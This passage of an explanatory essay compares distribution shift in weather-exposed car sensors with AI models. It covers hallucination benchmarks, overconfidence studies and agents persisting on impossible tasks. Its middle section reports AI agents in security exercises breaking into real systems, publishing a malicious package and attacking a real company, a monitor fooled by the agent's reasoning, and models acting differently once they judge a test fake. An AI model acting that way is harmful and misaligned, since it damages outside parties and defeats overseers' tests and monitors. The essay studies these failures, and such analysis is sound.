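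Those models are now old, and some newer ones do far better on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. It also measures the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4% on the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The questions have changed, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

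A model that knows more facts isn't necessarily better at recognising what it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and declines or only partly answers the other 10%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini is the better choice wherever a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

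Training can reduce confident errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding a model for answering factual questions it knows and declining the rest. Confident errors fell, while accuracy on the known questions stayed about the same. Developers can build such training because they can check which facts a model knows. Such training is harder to build for a long task that nobody has tried.

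In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success, though most were better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones. In another experiment, models could accept contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve half. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those were too high. Some models learned to accept fewer contracts after failing. On longer tasks, several became more overconfident as they worked.

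In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools that every successful agent had used. They told each model to judge whether the task was possible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks, and the worst model on 73.9%. Up to 6% of the tasks may have been possible, too few to explain these rates. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%, so the rate depends on the design of the whole system as well as on the model.

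### An agent that treated the real internet as a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the AI company Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

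This partly resembles a car that enters fog without detecting it, because the agent carried on even though conditions differed from the stated ones. Evidence of the difference was available in the tool outputs. When separate copies of the model judged each output on its own, they classed 79% as coming from real systems. During the exercise, the model clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps.

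One type of monitor would have failed because it read the agent's reasoning and accepted the argument that the environment was simulated. The same error therefore affected both the agent and the monitor, a problem similar to the one with Tesla's cameras. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave the test environment, reliably caught this behaviour.

But better detection of changed conditions would not have been enough in these cases. A camera network gains nothing by mistaking fog for clear air, whereas the agent had a task, and treating its surroundings as fake gave it a reason to continue. When Anthropic replayed one decision with clearer signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clearer signs. Only an unambiguous statement that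 the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

An agent is also harder to test than a lidar in a fog chamber, because the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models took these actions only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was fake, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

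### An engineering problem or the easy end of a harder one

The weather findings give considerable support to the view that distribution shift is an engineering problem. Broader training data reduced the cameras' losses, radar supplied information that lidar had lost in fog, and companies can keep cars out of storms. The results on tissue images and factual questions suggest that similar methods work elsewhere, at least where developers can identify the cause of the problem and reproduce it.

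The opposing view is that weather is an easy kind of distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model may face new laws, tools and hostile prompts, and that the automated judges used to score it may change too. It compares the problem to monitoring a dynamical system rather than certifying a fixed classifier. Developers also adapt their models to the tests, which makes the tests less informative, whereas improving a detector doesn't change the snow. And because these shifts have no scale of severity, a developer can't correct test results for harsher conditions the way a robotaxi company can for heavier snow.

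The second view seems right about agents, where neither the range of conditions nor the agent's response to them is well measured. Limiting exposure, a method used for weather, can still work for agents because it needs no severity scale, only a boundary that holds whether or not the system recognises it. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. However, an isolated agent can't do work that requires internet access, and the isolation needs to be checked from outside. The limit in the instructions for these exercises was right, but the network did not enforce it. A test of the connection before each run could have revealed the error.
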